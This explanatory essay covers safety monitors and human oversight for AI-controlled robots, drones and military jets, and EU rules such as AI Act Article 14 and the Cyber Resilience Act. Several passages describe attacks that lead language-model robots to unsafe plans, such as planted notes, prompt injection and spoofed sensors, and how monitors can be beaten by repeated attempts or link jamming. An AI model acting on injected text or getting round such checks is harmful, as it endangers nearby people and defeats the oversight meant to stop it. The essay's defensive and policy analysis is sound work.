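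Gentle braking needs a longer clear view ahead, which a vehicle on a winding street may not have. An attacker can still use a false obstacle to slow every passing vehicle, but this is much more tolerable than emergency stops.

### Harms that no instrument measures

Height, load and distance are easy to limit because instruments measure them, but many harms have no measurable boundary. A monitor can keep a weapon locked outside a marked area, but it can't measure whether the aircraft ahead is hostile. In the sign experiments, a limit on height and speed wouldn't have kept the drones from landing on the wrong roof, but a list of approved landing sites would have if someone had drawn it up beforehand.

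Designers can often replace a rule against a hard-to-define harm with a stricter limit that is easy to measure. A kitchen robot can't measure whether it is frightening a child, but it can stay two metres away from every person. The limit makes the robot less useful, and the designer has to anticipate the harm.

A fallback that is safe for one machine can also be dangerous when many machines use it. In San Francisco, for example, stopped robotaxis blocked streets. Guardrails' backup turn works in empty airspace, but the system turns left or right depending on which turn is shorter, so two aircraft on converging paths towards the same geofence could turn into each other. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work. The safe set for a group has to include the distances between the machines, and their fallbacks have to be compatible, for example by giving each aircraft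 its own altitude for the turn. That requires either a communication link or a rule that everyone adopted beforehand.

### Monitors for robots that run on language and vision models

Researchers have begun to add such monitors to robots that get their plans from language models. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), by Zachary Ravichandran and co-authors, describes RoboGuard, which checks a plan before the robot moves. A separate, trusted language model first turns general rules, such as not blocking emergency exits, into precise constraints for the robot's current surroundings. Conventional software then compares the plan with those constraints and changes it where they conflict. In tests with attacks designed to make the robot misbehave, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5% without reducing performance on safe plans.

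This approach can handle rules that no single measurement expresses, but it gives up part of Simplex's strength because the trusted model is itself a language model, which engineers cannot verify as they would a short formula. The approach also depends on the robot's knowledge of its surroundings, so a false map would produce the wrong constraints. At a failure rate of 2.5%, an attacker who could make forty independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

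*VLSA* (2025) places a control barrier function between a robot arm and the vision-language-action model that moves it. Such a model turns camera images and a spoken or written request directly into movements. In the paper's experiments, the arm avoided obstacles more often with the barrier and also completed more of its tasks. But the barrier only prevents collisions with detected obstacles, so it would not stop the arm from putting fruit in the wrong basket if a planted note causes the model to do so.

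The two methods guard against different dangers, and a robot could use both. RoboGuard can reject a plan to enter a forbidden room, while a barrier function can stop the robot's arm when someone unexpectedly reaches across the table. Even with both, the motors would still need a hard limit on force or speed.

### From test pilots to uncrewed aircraft

VISTA has continued to fly with AI agents. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in it for an hour of simulated combat at up to 5 g. Task & Purpose reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Lockheed Martin later tested an agent that evades missiles in more than 100 test points, with pilots aboard who could disengage it, according to the company's account in The Aviationist (2026).

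The most important change for security came in tests that ended in April 2026, in which the agent itself locked onto a crewed T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. In the 2023 dogfights, people had locked onto the targets. Lockheed counted 27 intercepts in eight flights. An opponent can try to deceive an infrared sensor with flares, so the agent now has an input that enemies already know how to attack. A monitor that used the same sensor to keep the jet away from other aircraft would share that weakness. In a parallel programme, the school also tested stricter safety rules to keep agents within limits set by the operator, though Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results.

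In July 2026 an AI agent flew an F-16 from the regular fleet for the first time under a programme called VENOM. Engineers had added a kit that operates the flight controls without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). DARPA (2026) describes the pilot as on the loop.

These flights prepare for the more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft that the Air Force expects to field. Crewed fighters will direct these aircraft, but no safety pilot will be aboard to take over when the monitor trips. Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no military or civil way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. A separately verified monitor could help provide one, but its last fallback would have to be automatic,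 such as turning away from danger and flying home. A remote pilot could take over only while the radio link worked, and an enemy would have good reason to jam it.

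## Rules that call for human oversight

Rules for civilian machines, like the tests of the AI-flown F-16, rely heavily on a person who watches and steps in, but they seldom specify how quickly that person must act. California gives robotaxi companies two minutes to direct their cars out of a closed area. The European Union's AI Act, its Cyber Resilience Act and an international guide for operators of industrial plant apply much more widely but set no such limit.

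### Voluntary advice for industrial plant

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published a guide to AI in operational technology (OT). The US cyber security agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre produced *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners that include the German, Dutch and British authorities. The guide is voluntary and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

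The guide has four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff in them. They should ask whether a plant needs AI, since an established method may be enough. They should decide who is responsible for the system and test it away from production equipment. They should build in oversight and make sure the system can fail safely.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. By safety they mean physical safety. They explain that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. A language model could still suggest when to service a pump, but it should not decide whether a worker is too close to a press.

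"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of plant without a human in the loop, partly because of delay. But a person is usually slower than the model, so adding one cannot make a late command arrive sooner. Delay is a better reason to keep AI out of fast control loops. The agencies acknowledge that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors and built-in points at which a person can intervene.

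They also want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. For example, staff can still hear a worn bearing even if an intruder has falsified the data on their screen.

Another recommendation is to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 movements a day, of which one is dangerous. If it catches 99% of dangerous movements and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the supervisor gets about 100 false alarms for every real one. She will probably start to dismiss the alarms.

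Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to know how to bypass the AI, and emergency plans should cover both its failure and attacks on it. Manual control is a good fallback only if staff keep practising it. The agencies, like Bainbridge, worry that staff will lose the skill.

### What Article 14 requires

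The AI Act calls the company that develops an AI system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Its oversight rule, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table compares the abilities an overseer must have with what is possible when a machine can cause harm in half a second.

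| The overseer must be able to | With half a second to harm |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Possible through training, and by watching for patterns over many actions |
| Stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much | Possible, but awareness does not give her more time |
| Interpret its output correctly | Possible afterwards, from the logs |
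| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Possible before it starts, but too late for a single action |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Too late for the first harmful action, but perhaps in time for the next |

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and a person does not have to approve each action, so a human on the loop can satisfy the article. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

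Requiring a stop to end in a safe state is useful because halting is not always safe, as the San Francisco blackout showed. The article sets no time limit, though, so a lot depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. A stop button that nobody can reach in time arguably fails that test, but no court has ruled on this because the article does not apply yet.

The duty to make output interpretable may also be hard to meet. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial plant.

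### Which machines it covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include safety components in the running of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists the product laws. Article 14 applies directly to certain AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices, but aircraft and motor vehicles remain mainly under their own laws. A robotaxi in Europe would therefore fall largely outside Article 14. The Act also exempts purely military systems such as the AI-flown F-16.

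The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products in Annex I.

A company that sells the first unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties. A private electricity company could therefore buy a new AI controller in 2029 that does not comply with Article 14. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Providers that often replace the underlying AI model might lose the exemption quickly if regulators count a new AI model as a significant change.

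The amendment also redefined "safety component". Its explanatory text excludes systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance. A company might argue that its agent for scheduling half a million water heaters merely saves customers money, but that description should not decide whether the agent is excluded, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, and switching all those heaters on at once could do that.

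### Security duties for connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to industrial sensors. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists exemptions for medical devices, motor vehicles, aviation products and defence. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design the products the Act covers securely and ship them with secure settings. They must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

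Secure settings should eliminate factory passwords like those attackers used at the Polish wind and solar farms, but only in newer products. The design rules generally do not apply to older products unless those products are substantially modified. The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates, installed automatically by default where suitable. According to its explanatory text, automatic installation may not suit industrial plant, where a badly timed update could interrupt work.

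Under the Act, a product includes any cloud service it needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for that service. DJI's servers would therefore count as part of its vacuums, so the Act could have covered the broker's missing permission check.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

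The reports go through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that staff must type each notification into a form, because the first version does not connect to other software. The national team that receives a report forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, who might then disconnect a device. This process is too slow to stop a worm like Mirai, but it could help against one that takes days to double.

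According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duty also covers products that are no longer supported, although the duty to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an exploited flaw that it no longer has to repair.

### Why a secure device can still decide badly

These duties concern flaws in a product and the protection of its data and functions. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited only if reliable evidence shows that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident counts as severe if, for example, it could weaken the protection of important data or functions, or let malicious code run.

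If someone tricks a sensor into giving a false reading and an agent shuts off the ventilation as a result, the decision is dangerous even though the device is secure. The Act imposes no general duty to show that such decisions are safe, that a person can reverse them, or that the machine has a sensible fallback.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. A planted note exploits a weakness in the product, so a regulator could treat it as an exploited vulnerability. But the period for filing the final report starts only when a remedy exists, and researchers doubt that today's language models can be made fully resistant. A partial remedy, such as masking text in the camera image, might be enough to start that period.

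A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the corresponding cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It must still meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 separately.

### A factory robot guided by a language model

Suppose a German food factory uses robot arms to pack boxes. A language model that can also interpret camera images chooses each box and where to put it, and the manufacturer sends new versions of the model over the internet. Each arm's gripper moves at 1.5 metres a second. One supervisor watches twelve robots on a screen.

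Article 14 will not apply to these robots directly. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the group of products that have their own rules, to avoid overlap between two laws. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Its general safety rules may therefore apply for up to a year and a half without the new AI requirements. EUROGIP expects the effect to depend on how the Commission words those requirements.

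EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, objects to the change because harms from AI "do not fit neatly into product safety boxes". Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* blames the change on sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. Machinery law is a reasonable place for rules on a moving robot arm, because its inspectors already deal with crushing and collisions. The criticism is stronger if the robot's camera also monitors how fast people work.

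**Before operation**, the manufacturer can meet most of its duties by assessing the risks, removing shared passwords, signing its updates and providing a stop button. The factory can consider whether a fixed program would pack the boxes just as well. If both follow the agencies' advice, they will also keep the language model out of safety decisions and give each arm a laser scanner that can stop its motors directly.

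The scanner has to detect an approaching worker early enough. If she walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a gripper that is moving towards her, the distance needed is at most

(1.6 + 1.5) × time to stop

A scanner and brakes that take half a second in total to stop the robot need 1.55 metres of clear floor around it, before any margin for error. If the supervisor had to notice the danger and press the button, and this took three seconds including braking, the distance would be 9.3 metres, which is more than most factories have.

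The supervisor cannot approve each movement while the robots are operating. If each robot packs a box every four seconds, the twelve make 10,800 decisions an hour. She can pause a robot that keeps misplacing boxes, and the factory can try a new model on one arm before installing it on the others. If performance falls below a preset level, the robots can return to a fixed packing program. The logs should list the model under its own identity, as CISA and its partners recommend, so that investigators can tell its commands from hers.

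**After an incident.** The duty to report depends on the cause.

| Event | Report under the Cyber Resilience Act | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker sends altered software through the manufacturer's update channel | Yes, with an early warning within 24 hours | The factory follows its plan for attacks on the AI |
| Someone sticks a note on a box, and the arm stacks boxes across a fire exit | Perhaps, if reliable evidence shows malicious use | The factory clears the exit and stops using the model |
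| The model mistakes a worker's arm for a package and injures him, with no attacker | Probably not | The future machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents |

The factory could respond the same way in all three cases, since it has to stop the arm and return to a safe method whatever the cause. It also relies on voluntary guidance more for this response than for anything else.

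### Whether a nominal overseer helps

After the injury in the last row, an investigator might ask why the supervisor did not press the button. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person in an automated system can take the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

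In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies give false reassurance about faulty systems. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. Green studied government decisions, where an official may have hours to think, so his conclusion applies more strongly when a person has half a second to respond to a robot.

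Staff at the Polish heating plant restored their controllers before customers lost heat, and a safety pilot saved the Texas drone. Both had enough time and could act without relying on the false data or the failed controllers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is therefore too broad in claiming that there is no evidence that such oversight works.

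The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defend a form of human control that does not depend on fast reactions. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they argue that a machine can be under human control if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. On the practical side, CISA and its partners say people should set safety limits beforehand and remain able to bypass the AI or switch it off.

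The two sides are largely compatible in the case of the factory robot. The engineer who chose the scanner's distance and the manager who assigned twelve robots to one supervisor had time to think and could have decided otherwise, so they should answer for a collision that took half a second. The supervisor can fairly answer for ignoring misplaced boxes for an hour.

Article 14 partly supports this division, because it makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the 2026 amendment weakened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

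Article 14 also does not expressly require anyone to test overseers with realistic failures, though Green asks for something close to that. The factory could test its supervisor cheaply by leaving the scanner on, moving a dummy into an arm's path without warning, and timing her response. If she needs three seconds, the factory's safety documents should not name her as the protection against collisions.
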